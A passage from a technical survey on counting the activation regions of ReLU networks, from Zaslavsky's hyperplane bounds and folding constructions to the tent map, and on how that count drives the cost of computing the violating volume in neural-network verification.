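# The number of linear regions of ReLU networks and the cost of summing violating volume over them

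## Activation regions and the violating volume as a sum

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each hidden unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The name comes from "rectified linear unit", the function max(0, t). Because this function consists of two linear pieces, the network divides its input space into finitely many convex cells and computes an affine function on each one, meaning a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. Such networks classify images, choose actions for robots and, in the standard benchmark ACAS Xu, issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft.

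Formal verification of a network usually establishes either that the network meets a stated property for every input in some range or that it fails on at least one. A failure result doesn't show how much of the range is bad. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, pointed out that yes-or-no answers cannot rank two networks that both fail somewhere, and proposed measuring the violation rate, which is the share of the inputs under consideration that lead to a forbidden output. On a continuous range, this rate is the violating volume divided by the volume of the range. The violating volume is the sum of the violating volumes in each of the network's cells, with no double counting. However, the sum may have an enormous number of terms, and each term is the volume of a body with as many dimensions as the network has inputs.

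### From a pattern to a polytope

Let the network have n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, with N hidden neurons in all. Layer i applies a weight matrix Wᵢ and a bias vector bᵢ to the outputs of the previous layer, which gives the vector uᵢ of pre-activations, the inputs to its ReLUs. A neuron is active at an input x if its pre-activation is positive, and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern at x is a string of N bits, one for each hidden neuron, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

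Now fix a pattern in advance. An active ReLU passes its number through unchanged and an inactive one replaces it with zero, so the ReLUs of layer i act together as a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a one for each active neuron and a zero for each inactive one. Nothing nonlinear remains, and substitution does the rest:

u₁ = W₁x + b₁

u₂ = W₂D₁u₁ + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂

Chaudhari and Moura (2025) write the general step as a recursion in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*. The recursion starts from C₁ = W₁ and d₁ = b₁, and each later layer has Cᵢ = WᵢDᵢ₋₁Cᵢ₋₁ and dᵢ = WᵢDᵢ₋₁dᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. Every pre-activation is then an affine function of the original input, uᵢ = Cᵢx + dᵢ, and one more step of the same kind gives the network's output.

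Each bit of the pattern gives one linear inequality in x. A neuron's row of Cᵢx + dᵢ must be greater than zero if the neuron is active and at most zero if it is inactive. (Chaudhari and Moura's lemma has a minus sign before d, which contradicts their recursion.) Describing a region of a deep network therefore takes one inequality per hidden neuron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the same count. Each region is a convex polyhedron because it is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities.

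The polyhedron must be bounded to have a finite volume, so the inputs are restricted to the domain over which the property must hold. This domain is a polytope, usually a box. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) notes that without such a restriction, the preimage of even a single output value can be a union of unbounded polyhedra. A box adds 2n₀ inequalities and makes every region a polytope. Some of the polytope's faces may be missing because of the strict inequalities, but this does not change its volume.

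In a deep network, the inputs that activate a neuron need not form a convex set. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with one input x, two neurons in the first layer, hₐ = max(0, x) and h_b = max(0, 1 − x), and one in the second, h_c = max(0, 4hₐ + 2h_b − 3). Neuron c is active when x is below −1/2 or above 1/2, but not in between. Once the first layer's activation pattern is fixed, the pre-activation of c is linear in x, so it changes sign at most once. It is −1 − 2x when only b is active, 2x − 1 when both a and b are active, and 4x − 3 when only a is active. Together, the two layers divide the axis into five intervals, each with a different activation pattern.

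Three neurons could have eight patterns, but three of them never occur, because x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 1, and 4x − 3 is positive wherever x is at least 1. Such gaps are normal. Another drawing by Serra and colleagues shows a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each, which allows 64 patterns, but the plane is divided into only 20 regions.

### The regions partition the domain

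For any input in the domain, each neuron receives a number that is either greater than zero or not, so the input has exactly one pattern. The regions therefore share no points and together cover the domain.

An input satisfies all N inequalities for a pattern a if and only if its pattern is a. The inequalities were derived by assuming that the pattern was a, so every input with that pattern satisfies them. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove the converse by induction over the layers in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The pre-activations of the first layer do not depend on any pattern, so the first n₁ inequalities hold exactly when the first-layer neurons are in the states that a prescribes. If all neurons up to some layer are in their prescribed states, then the outputs of that layer are the affine functions from the substitution,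 and so are the next layer's pre-activations. The next block of inequalities therefore holds exactly when the next layer's neurons are in their prescribed states.

The volume formula follows at once. Let U be the unsafe output set, the set of outputs that the property forbids, let Pₐ be the part of the domain with pattern a, and let Cₐx + dₐ be the network's output there. Then

violating volume = Σₐ vol( Pₐ ∩ {x : Cₐx + dₐ is in U} ),

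with one term for each pattern that occurs in the domain. Dividing by the volume of the domain gives the violation rate.

This also works when some inputs are more likely than others. Chaudhari and Moura draw inputs from a mixture of Gaussians and obtain the density of the network's output as a sum of integrals over the same disjoint regions. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) similarly averages a sensitivity measure over a compact input space, weighting each activation pattern by the volume of its region.

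### A worked example

Let the domain be the unit square, with inputs x and y between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − y), and its output is f = h₁ + h₂. An output above 1/2 counts as a violation.

Neuron h₁ switches between off and on at one diagonal of the square, and h₂ does so at the other. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, each of area 1/4, which are the four activation regions.

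| h₁, h₂ | Region | f on the region | Violating part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | x + y ≤ 1, x ≤ y | 0 | none | 0 |
| on, off | x + y > 1, x ≤ y | x + y − 1 | x + y > 3/2 | 1/16 |
| off, on | x + y ≤ 1, x > y | x − y | x − y > 1/2 | 1/16 |
| on, on | x + y > 1, x > y | 2x − 1 | x > 3/4 | 3/16 |

In the second row, the line x + y = 3/2 cuts off a right triangle with legs of 1/2 and area 1/8, and the region is the half of that triangle above the diagonal x = y, so its area is 1/16. The region in the third row is the mirror image at the lower right corner. In the last row, the region has height 2x − 1 at each x, and the integral of 2x − 1 from 3/4 to 1 is 3/16. The violating volume is 0 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 5/16, which is also the violation rate because the square has area 1.

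The same set can be described without using the regions. A sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of the four sums obtained by keeping or dropping each one, so f is the maximum of 0, x + y − 1, x − y and 2x − 1. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when x + y > 3/2, or x − y > 1/2, or x > 3/4. Within the square, these three sets have areas 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. This total counts some area twice, because the set x > 3/4 overlaps each of the two corner triangles in an area of 3/32. The triangles do not overlap each other, so subtracting these two overlaps gives the correct area, 16/32 − 6/32 = 5/16.

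This add-and-subtract procedure is called inclusion–exclusion. For k overlapping sets, it can need a term for every non-empty selection of them, which is 2ᵏ − 1 terms. Three sets give seven terms, two of which are zero here. With five neurons and positive output weights, the same rewriting can produce 31 half-spaces and about 2.1 billion terms, whereas five neurons have at most 32 activation patterns.

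In this example, the violating volume can also be found without summing over regions. Because f is a maximum of affine functions, the safe inputs form a single convex polygon, with x + y ≤ 3/2, x − y ≤ 1/2 and x ≤ 3/4. Its area is 11/16, so the violating volume is 1 − 11/16 = 5/16, as before. This shortcut can fail if even one output weight is negative, because f may then not be convex, but the sum over regions works for any weights.

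Marzari and colleagues also add up disjoint pieces, but their pieces are boxes. Their exact algorithm repeatedly halves the domain until each box is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds the sizes of the unsafe ones. On a small network with two inputs and a grid of spacing 0.01, it finds 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. On the continuous unit square, the halving would never end, because boxes cannot exactly fit a slanted line such as x + y = 3/2. Summing over activation regions instead gives the exact area in four terms.

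### When the unsafe outputs form a union

Activation regions prevent overlap between different terms of the sum, but not within a single term.

If the unsafe output set is one polyhedron, an intersection of half-spaces, then the inputs in a region that map into it are those that satisfy a few more linear inequalities. These inputs form one polytope, so the region's term in the sum is a single volume. The condition "f exceeds 1/2" defines one half-space. For a classifier with one score per label, "label 1 wins" also defines one polyhedron, because it means that y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ y₃ and so on all hold. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restricts its output sets to single polyhedra. One of its examples is a parking task with two inputs and four labels, where the goal is to describe the part of the input square that the network assigns to parking lot 1.

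"The label is not c" is the usual way to express a classifier's mistake. It holds when at least one other label beats c (y₁ > y_c, or y₂ > y_c, and so on). With m labels, this is a union of m − 1 half-spaces, and inside each activation region it becomes a union of up to m − 1 overlapping polytopes. Summing their volumes counts the overlaps more than once, and correcting the sum by inclusion–exclusion could take 511 terms in every region for ten labels. *The inverse problem for neural networks* computes the set of inputs that map into a union of polyhedra, and the overlaps don't matter for describing that set.

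An example with a single region shows this. On the unit square again, let two hidden neurons pass x and y through unchanged, and let labels A, B and C have scores x, y and 1/2. Both neurons are active throughout the interior. The label is not C when x > 1/2 or y > 1/2. Each condition covers half the square and they overlap in a quarter, so the true area is 3/4, but adding the two areas gives 1.

One fix is to measure the correctly labelled part of each region and subtract it. Within a region, the inputs given the correct label c form a single polyhedron, so the violating volume is the region's volume minus that polyhedron's volume, which is 1 − 1/4 in the example. Because the regions together fill the domain, we can sum the correctly labelled volumes and subtract the total from the volume of the domain, without measuring each whole region separately. Zhang and colleagues also state their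 quantitative properties in terms of correct outputs, asking whether at least a given proportion of the inputs has the right output. Requiring at least 0.9 of the inputs to have the right label means requiring a violation rate of at most 0.1.

The other fix is to split each region by the winning label. The sets where A wins and where B wins overlap only at ties, and each is a single polyhedron. In the example, each has area 3/8, so the sum is again 3/4. This requires computing m − 1 volumes per region instead of one, but it also shows how much of the violating volume each wrong label accounts for.

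Ties usually occupy a set with no volume, but they can fill an entire region. Serra and colleagues, for instance, define their networks without a bias in the output layer, so all labels tie with a score of exactly zero wherever the whole last hidden layer is inactive. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the lowest-numbered label, makes one side of each comparison strict and restores disjointness.

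The same idea can be applied mechanically to properties with a more complicated logical form. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) allows any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and sums over complete assignments of true and false to all the inequalities. This automatically splits an "or" into disjoint cells. The label example would yield three squares of area 1/4: only x above 1/2, only y above 1/2, and both. However, m − 1 comparisons can generate up to 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 violating cells within one region, while splitting by the winner needs at most m − 1.

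### Activation regions and linear regions

Much of the literature counts "linear regions", but authors define the term differently. Serra and colleagues define a linear region as the set of inputs with one activation pattern, which is an activation region as defined above. They mention in a footnote that other authors mean a maximal connected set on which the network is linear. Stargalla and colleagues sorted 22 papers by the definition they use and found six definitions, no two equivalent. Their small example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and no biases that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

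| Name in the six-way comparison | Meaning | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | an activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | a cell in the smallest possible division into convex polyhedra with one affine function each | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest open connected set with one affine function | 3 |
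| Closed connected region | the same with closed sets of full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest set of full dimension with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The function is 0 on the upper left quadrant. On the upper right quadrant it is −x above the diagonal and −y below it, and on the lower half-plane it is also −y. That makes three affine functions. The region where the function is −y, made up of the lower half-plane and a 45-degree wedge above it, is not convex, so any division into convex pieces must split it into at least two. The activation patterns split it into three, because the neuron that computes max(0, x) switches on halfway across the lower half-plane without affecting the output. The other two activation regions are the left and right halves of the horizontal axis, which have their own patterns but no area.

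The volume sum uses activation regions even though they outnumber linear regions. Each activation region is convex and is defined by inequalities that can be read off from the weights. A linear region, in the sense of a maximal connected set, comes with no such inequalities, so finding one requires computing activation regions and then merging neighbours. The result may be non-convex, in which case it has to be cut up again before a polytope routine can measure it. Merging is also error-prone. Stargalla and colleagues show that a published algorithm, which joins regions whenever they touch and have the same function, does not produce the closed connected regions it was meant to count.

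Merging regions would not save much in most networks either. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for almost every choice of weights and biases, any two activation regions have different gradients if each has at least one active neuron in every layer. The main exception occurs when all neurons in a layer are inactive, which makes the output constant across many activation patterns.

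Low-dimensional regions have zero volume, so the sum only needs to include the full-dimensional activation regions that meet the input domain. We write R for the number of these regions. In the example, R is 5 for any box around the origin.

The same network shows why a neuron with a pre-activation of zero must count as inactive. Hanin and Rolnick require every pre-activation in a region to be strictly positive or strictly negative, which leaves out the points where any pre-activation is zero. For almost all weights, those points have no volume. In Stargalla and colleagues' example they fill the plane, because one neuron in the second layer has a pre-activation of zero wherever y ≥ 0 and another wherever y ≤ 0. Under Hanin and Rolnick's definition, this network has no activation regions, and the volume sum would be zero. If zero counted as both active and inactive, the sum would be twice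 the true value.

### The cost of the sum

A yes-or-no verifier can stop at the first region that contains a violation, and checking each region takes little computation. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that many verification questions become convex problems once the activation pattern is fixed. An exact volume calculation can't stop early, because it must measure the violating volume in every region that reaches the unsafe set.

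Morettin and colleagues separate the computational difficulty into the number of convex polytopes and the difficulty of integrating over each one. They link the number of polytopes to the combinatorial complexity of the model, such as the number of neurons, and the difficulty of integration mainly to the number of dimensions, since exact volume computation is itself hard in high dimensions. Exact computation is feasible in small cases. They studied a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons that predicts whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. For one of the two training sets, they found that a higher hourly wage failed to go with a higher prediction in about 20% of the input volume. Such a property compares two runs of the network, which increases both difficulties. If both inputs vary freely, each pair of regions can form a separate piece, so the number of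 pieces can grow from R up to R², and the number of dimensions grows from n₀ to 2n₀.

R can be far smaller than the number of conceivable activation patterns. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports on nine networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons, over a domain in which three of the four inputs vary. Each network has about 2.1 million conceivable patterns, but the exact set of inputs on which the first advisory wins consisted of 131 polytopes on average.

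Once the regions are known, the time needed to compute the exact sum is R times the number of volumes the property requires in each region, times the time to compute one volume in n₀ dimensions. Splitting by the winning label or subtracting the complement keeps the number of volumes per region to at most m − 1. Adding neurons tends to increase R without changing n₀, and adding inputs makes each volume harder to compute even if R stays the same.

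## 1975–2016: hyperplane arrangements and the first exponential lower bounds

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero. With two inputs this is a line, and with three it is a plane. These hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, which are the activation regions. Geometers had already studied how to count such cells. Jakob Steiner studied the problem for lines in the plane in 1826, and Thomas Zaslavsky solved it for any number of dimensions in *Facing Up to Arrangements* (1975).

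### Counting the cells

It follows from Zaslavsky's theorem that m hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

cells, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects out of m. Hyperplanes in general position reach this maximum. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, define general position by two conditions: any p hyperplanes, with p at most d, meet in a set of dimension d − p, and no point lies on more than d of them. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point.

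The proof adds one hyperplane at a time. If the plane already contains m lines in general position, a new line in general position crosses them at m different points, which divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment splits one old cell in two, so the new line adds m + 1 cells. The empty plane is a single cell, and the totals after that are 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

The same step works in d dimensions. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old hyperplanes divide into pieces, and each piece splits one old cell. Writing r(m, d) for the number of cells,

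r(m + 1, d) = r(m, d) + r(m, d − 1).

The sum of binomial coefficients satisfies this rule because C(m, j) + C(m, j − 1) = C(m + 1, j), and it gives one cell when there are no hyperplanes. If the hyperplanes are not in general position, some crossings coincide or vanish, so the new hyperplane has fewer pieces and the total can only be smaller.

Zaslavsky's theorem also covers those cases, by relating the number of cells to the way the hyperplanes intersect (*On a Generalization of Zaslavsky's Theorem for Hyperplane Arrangements*, 2011). *An identity for the coefficients of characteristic polynomials of hyperplane arrangements* (2020) gives the formula as (−1)ᵈχ(−1), where χ is a polynomial that records the intersections. For lines in the plane, the number of cells is one, plus the number of lines, plus, for each crossing point, the number of lines through it minus one. Three lines through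 a single point therefore make 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 cells, one fewer than three lines in general position.

Hanin and Rolnick point out that the maximum behaves differently depending on how m compares with d. If m is at most d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ, so every activation pattern occurs. If m is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the sum is close to mᵈ/d!. For 24 neurons, the exact maximum is 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 with two inputs (the approximation gives 288), 55,455 with five and 4,540,386 with ten. From 24 inputs onwards it stays at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million.

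This settles the worst case for one hidden layer. Restricting the inputs to a bounded domain does not lower the maximum, because any arrangement can be shrunk and shifted until all its cells meet a given ball, as Pascanu and colleagues show. Hyperplanes chosen at random are almost always in general position, so nearly every network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 24 neurons reaches the maximum of 301 regions in the whole plane, although a particular box may miss some of them.

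For a fixed number of inputs, the number of terms in the volume sum for such a network grows only polynomially with the width, but the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs. Doubling the number of neurons in a wide layer therefore multiplies the maximum number of terms by about 4 with two inputs and by about 1,000 with ten.

### Folding the input space

If the first hidden layer of a deeper network maps several parts of the input space onto the same set of outputs, any cut the second layer makes in that set appears in each of those parts. Similarly, a sheet of paper folded twice and cut once has four cuts when unfolded.

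Pascanu and colleagues use two neurons to make one fold. The sum max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is the absolute value of x, which maps the negative half of the axis onto the positive half. Four neurons do this for both coordinates of the plane and map all four quadrants onto one. The sum needs no extra layer, because the next layer's weights can include it. The next layer also shifts the folded quadrant before folding again, so that the new fold lines run through it.

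For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of width 2n₀, each of the first L − 1 layers multiplies the number of regions by 2 to the power n₀. The last layer cuts the folded input space with hyperplanes in general position. With two inputs, two layers of four neurons can produce 4 × 11 = 44 regions, compared with at most 37 for one layer of eight. Three layers of four can produce 176, compared with at most 79 for one layer of twelve.

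For wider layers, the 2013 paper uses a different construction. It arranges the first layer so that ⌊n₁/n₀⌋ separate regions each activate their own group of n₀ neurons, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The next layer's weights map each of these regions onto a set that contains the unit ball, so the cells cut inside the ball appear once in every region. This gives only ⌊n₁/n₀⌋ copies per layer. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons, our running example, gets 4 × 4 × 37 = 592 regions.

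### From 592 regions to 9,472

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained many more copies by folding every input coordinate separately and several times over. The running example shows how this works. Let the input domain be the unit square, with coordinates x and y, and assign four of the first layer's eight neurons to x and four to y. The neurons for x compute

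max(0, 4x), max(0, 8x − 2), max(0, 8x − 4), max(0, 8x − 6).

Now combine them with alternating signs: the first minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth. Between 0 and 1/4 only the first neuron is active, and the result rises from 0 to 1. At 1/4 the second neuron switches on with twice the slope and the opposite sign, so the result falls back to 0 at x = 1/2. It rises to 1 again at 3/4 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Each quarter of the interval therefore covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 exactly once. (The neurons in the 2014 paper fold longer intervals, and the biases printed in its illustration place the folds half a unit apart, whereas its proof requires a full unit. The version here follows the proof, rescaled to the unit interval.)

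The neurons for y do the same. Together, the two groups divide the square into a 4 × 4 grid of small squares and map each of the 16 onto the full unit square, with some of them mirrored. Because the first layer's eight lines are parallel to the axes, they divide the whole plane into only 25 cells, whereas eight lines in general position make 37.

The second layer absorbs the alternating sums into its weights and repeats the construction on the folded square. Its 4 × 4 grid appears in each of the 16 small squares, which gives 256 squares with sides of 1/16. The first two layers together map each of these squares onto the full unit square.

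The third layer doesn't need to fold anything, so its eight lines can be in general position, with all 37 of their cells inside the unit square. Every one of the 256 small squares contains a copy of this pattern. No two of the resulting cells have the same activation pattern, and the network has

R = 256 × 37 = 9,472

regions on the unit square. One hidden layer with the same 24 neurons can have at most 301, and would need 138 neurons to reach 9,472.

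The general bound follows by counting in the same way. Each of the n₀ coordinates receives ⌊n_l/n₀⌋ neurons in layer l and is folded into that many segments. The segments of different coordinates combine into a grid, so the layer multiplies the number of copies by ⌊n_l/n₀⌋ to the power n₀. The last layer contributes the full Zaslavsky sum. If every layer has at least n₀ neurons, the largest possible number of regions is therefore at least

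∏_{l=1}^{L−1} ⌊n_l/n₀⌋^{n₀} · Σ_{j=0}^{n₀} C(n_L, j).

Leftover neurons can increase the count. If the first two layers of the running example had nine neurons each instead of eight, one coordinate in each layer could have five segments, and the count would rise to 20 × 20 × 37 = 14,800.

The bound depends on how the neurons are distributed. For two inputs and 24 hidden neurons, it gives these values:

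| Hidden layers | Calculation | Regions the network can have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 24 | 301 | at most 301 |
| 2 layers of 12 | 36 × 79 | at least 2,844 |
| 3 layers of 8 | 256 × 37 | at least 9,472 |
| 4 layers of 6 | 729 × 22 | at least 16,038 |
| 6 layers of 4 | 1,024 × 11 | at least 11,264 |
| 12 layers of 2 | 1 × 4 | at least 4 |

The bound in the last row reflects a limit of the construction more than a limit of narrow networks. Folding a coordinate takes at least two neurons, and a layer of width two has only one per coordinate. For three such layers the bound is also 4, but the drawing by Serra and colleagues mentioned earlier shows a network of that shape with 20 regions. Later papers improved the lower bound and added upper bounds.

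For L layers of equal width n, the bound grows roughly as (n/n₀)^{(L−1)n₀} · n^{n₀}. This is exponential in depth, whereas the maximum for a single layer with the same Ln neurons grows only as (Ln)^{n₀}. The input dimension n₀ appears in both exponents of the bound. With three inputs and twelve neurons per layer, which keeps four neurons per input in each layer, the running example would have a bound of 4,096 × 299, or about 1.2 million regions. Extra inputs can therefore add terms to the volume sum as well as make each term harder to compute.

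### The tent map

One input and two neurons per layer are enough to show the same effect with almost no geometry. Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) uses the tent map, which equals 2x for x between 0 and 1/2 and 2(1 − x) for x between 1/2 and 1. On this interval it equals max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2), which is the folding construction with two segments. Its outputs, like its inputs, lie between 0 and 1, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as the reason one tent can feed directly into another.

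Composing the tent map with itself L times takes L hidden layers of two neurons each. The first layer produces two linear segments, one rising and one falling. Each further layer doubles the number of segments, because the new output rises and falls once over every existing segment. After L layers the unit interval is divided into 2ᴸ segments of length 2⁻ᴸ, on which the output alternately rises from 0 to 1 and falls from 1 to 0. *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2023) uses a different fold, with three neurons per layer, that triples the number of segments each time.

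Telgarsky explains the advantage of depth by comparing addition with composition. If two functions of one variable have k and l linear pieces, their sum has at most k + l pieces, but their composition can have kl. Widening a layer adds more functions to the sum, while adding a layer composes them. With one input, a hidden layer of m neurons makes at most m + 1 pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs 2ᴸ − 1 neurons to reproduce the composed tent. For L = 20, that is 1,048,575 neurons, compared with 40 in the deep network.

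Telgarsky asked whether a small shallow network that cannot match every segment of a function could still approximate it. The test case was 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with two neurons in each of 2k layers labels all of them correctly. For k = 23, or about 8.4 million points, that network has 92 neurons, but any ReLU network with two layers of at most 512 neurons each mislabels at least one sixth of the points.

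In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the result to average error over a cube of any dimension. For every k, he constructed a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ nodes. Replacing a deep network with a much shallower one therefore does not always avoid a large region count.

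### A sum of 2ᴸ equal terms

Let the input domain be the interval from 0 to 1, let the network be the tent map composed L times, and count an output above 1/2 as a violation. On each of the 2ᴸ segments the output moves steadily between 0 and 1, so it is above 1/2 on exactly half of the segment. Each region contributes 2⁻ᴸ/2 to the violating volume, and the full sum is

2ᴸ × 2⁻ᴸ/2 = 1/2.

With three layers, the sum has eight terms of 1/16 each. With 60 layers and 120 neurons, it has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ terms, and a computer adding a million per second would need more than 36,000 years to get the total of 1/2.

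The inputs that one tent maps into an interval of length ℓ form two intervals of length ℓ/2, so their total length is also ℓ. The unsafe outputs lie between 1/2 and 1, an interval of length 1/2, so the inputs that reach it through any number of tents also have total length 1/2. If the threshold were t instead of 1/2, the violation rate would be 1 − t at every depth.

The volume is simple here, but the violating set consists of 2ᴸ⁻¹ separate intervals. A method that lists them all therefore has an exponentially long output, unlike one that only has to report the volume.

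The running example allows a similar shortcut. Its first two layers map each of the 256 small squares onto the unit square, enlarging all areas by the same factor, so the violating part takes up the same fraction of every small square. This fraction is the violation rate of the last layer alone on the unit square, which can be found by computing 37 terms instead of 9,472.

A network can have many linear regions and still have violating volumes that are easy to compute. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) restates Telgarsky's 2016 theorem, whose hard function depends on only one input coordinate. The composed tent, applied to one coordinate of an n₀-dimensional box, cuts the box into 2ᴸ parallel slabs. The violating part of each slab is also a box, so its volume is the product of its side lengths, and the violation rate is still 1/2.

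These shortcuts rely on the folds covering the whole interval. Suppose each tent has slopes of 1.9 and −1.9 instead of 2 and −2, so its peak height is 0.95. The share of inputs with an output above 1/2 is then about 0.474 after one layer, 0.499 after two and 0.552 after four. No input now produces an output between 0.95 and 1, and from the fifth layer onwards part of the set being traced back falls into that gap. Finding the volume now requires keeping track of where the pieces lie.

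### The weights behind the large counts

All of these lower bounds apply to the best choice of weights. They show that some network of a given shape has at least 9,472 regions, but not how many regions a trained or randomly initialised network of that shape has. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of some small trained networks exactly in 2018, and Hanin and Rolnick studied average counts in 2019.

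The tent map shows how much the number of regions can depend on the weights. If its slopes are 1 and −1, the peak is only 1/2. The second tent then never receives an input above 1/2, so its second neuron stays inactive and no further folding occurs. The same holds for every later layer, so the same architecture has only 2 regions at any depth, instead of 2ᴸ. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies more generally which functions become hard to represent when composed with themselves.

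Montúfar and colleagues argued that their networks are not isolated examples. A linear region has positive volume, so a sufficiently small change to the weights cannot remove it. The weights of any network with many regions therefore lie at the center of a small ball of weights that produce at least as many regions. Weights drawn uniformly from a bounded set containing this ball have a positive probability of landing in it. They add that this probability may be very small, so the argument gives no reason to expect such a network in practice.

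The tent's slopes give a reason to expect the opposite. If they are s and −s, with s between 1 and 2, the composed function has a slope of sᴸ or −sᴸ everywhere except at the folds. Its rises and falls therefore total sᴸ, and since no segment can cover a height greater than 1, there must be at least sᴸ segments. At a slope of 1.9, twenty layers still give at least about 376,000 of them. But the steepness grows along with the count, and Telgarsky noted that the slope of the original composed tent has a magnitude of exactly 2ᴸ. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) likewise described Telgarsky's functions as having an exponentially large Lipschitz parameter, the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input.

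*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures networks with a norm instead of counting their neurons. For every depth of at least two, the norm needed to represent the composed tent grows exponentially with L, and by that measure the benefit of depth disappears. Hanin and Rolnick argue that, in deep networks generally, a neuron can switch on and off many times across the input space only if its pre-activation swings over a wide range, or over a narrow range with a bias placed precisely inside it. They consider both unlikely under a proper initialisation and hard to learn by gradient descent.

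The many pieces of a folded network are also far from independent. With one output, the running example has 177 weights and biases, whereas specifying 9,472 unrelated affine functions of two inputs would take 28,416 numbers. Pascanu and colleagues saw this dependence as an advantage, arguing that a deep network with freely adjustable regions would badly overfit its training data. Telgarsky's 2016 paper quantifies the restriction. Some deep networks can match an exponentially long alternating pattern, but a network with a fixed layout and p parameters can fit few of the possible labellings. If the number of randomly labelled points is large enough relative to p and the depth, then with high probability every choice of parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong.

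## 2017–2020: tighter upper bounds and the first exact counts

The running example has two inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons each. The folding constructions show that some weights give it 9,472 regions, but they don't give an upper bound across all weights. Between 2017 and 2020, several papers lowered the known upper bound, and Serra and colleagues produced the first exact counts for trained networks.

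### From 2ᴺ to a product over the layers

Each of N hidden neurons is either active or inactive, so a network has at most 2ᴺ activation regions. The running example has 24 neurons, which gives a bound of 16,777,216. This bound does not account for geometry. The first layer's eight lines cut the plane into at most 37 cells, so at least 219 of that layer's 256 activation patterns never occur.

Zaslavsky's formula for hyperplane arrangements also applies to later layers. Inside one cell of the first layer, each second-layer neuron can switch on or off only along a single hyperplane, so the second layer divides the cell as a hyperplane arrangement would, although some of the hyperplanes may miss the cell. Multiplying the maximum number of pieces for each layer gives an upper bound on the network's number of regions.

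The formula also needs a dimension. The cells lie in a space of n₀ dimensions, so no layer can cut them in more than n₀ independent directions. A narrow layer reduces this number for every layer after it, because the later layers receive nothing but its few outputs. Montúfar's *Notes on the number of linear regions of deep neural networks* (2017) accordingly gives the bound

R ≤ ∏_{l=1}^{L} Σ_{j=0}^{d_l} C(n_l, j), where d_l = min(n₀, n₁, …, n_l).

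In the running example, every d_l is 2 and every factor is 37, so the bound is 37³ = 50,653, about 330 times smaller than 2²⁴.

Raghu and colleagues had shown earlier in 2017 that, for a fixed number of inputs n₀ and L layers of equal width n, the maximum number of regions grows no faster than n^{L·n₀}. The 2014 lower bound has the same power of n, so the rate of growth with width is settled. With two inputs and three wide layers, doubling every width multiplies both bounds by about 2⁶ = 64.

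The constant factor is less certain. Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, repeat Montúfar's observation that, for very wide layers, the upper bound exceeds the 2014 lower bound by a factor of at most e^{n₀(L−1)}. As the layers widen, the ratio approaches (n₀^{n₀}/n₀!)^{L−1}. For three layers, this limit is 4 with two inputs but about 7.6 million with ten, so the maximum number of regions is known much less precisely for networks with more inputs.

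### Inactive neurons and the dimension of the image

Montúfar's upper bound, a product over layers, treats all cells of a layer alike. Serra and colleagues tightened it by observing that when many neurons are inactive on a cell, the layer's output there has a lower maximum dimension, so later layers can divide the cell into fewer regions.

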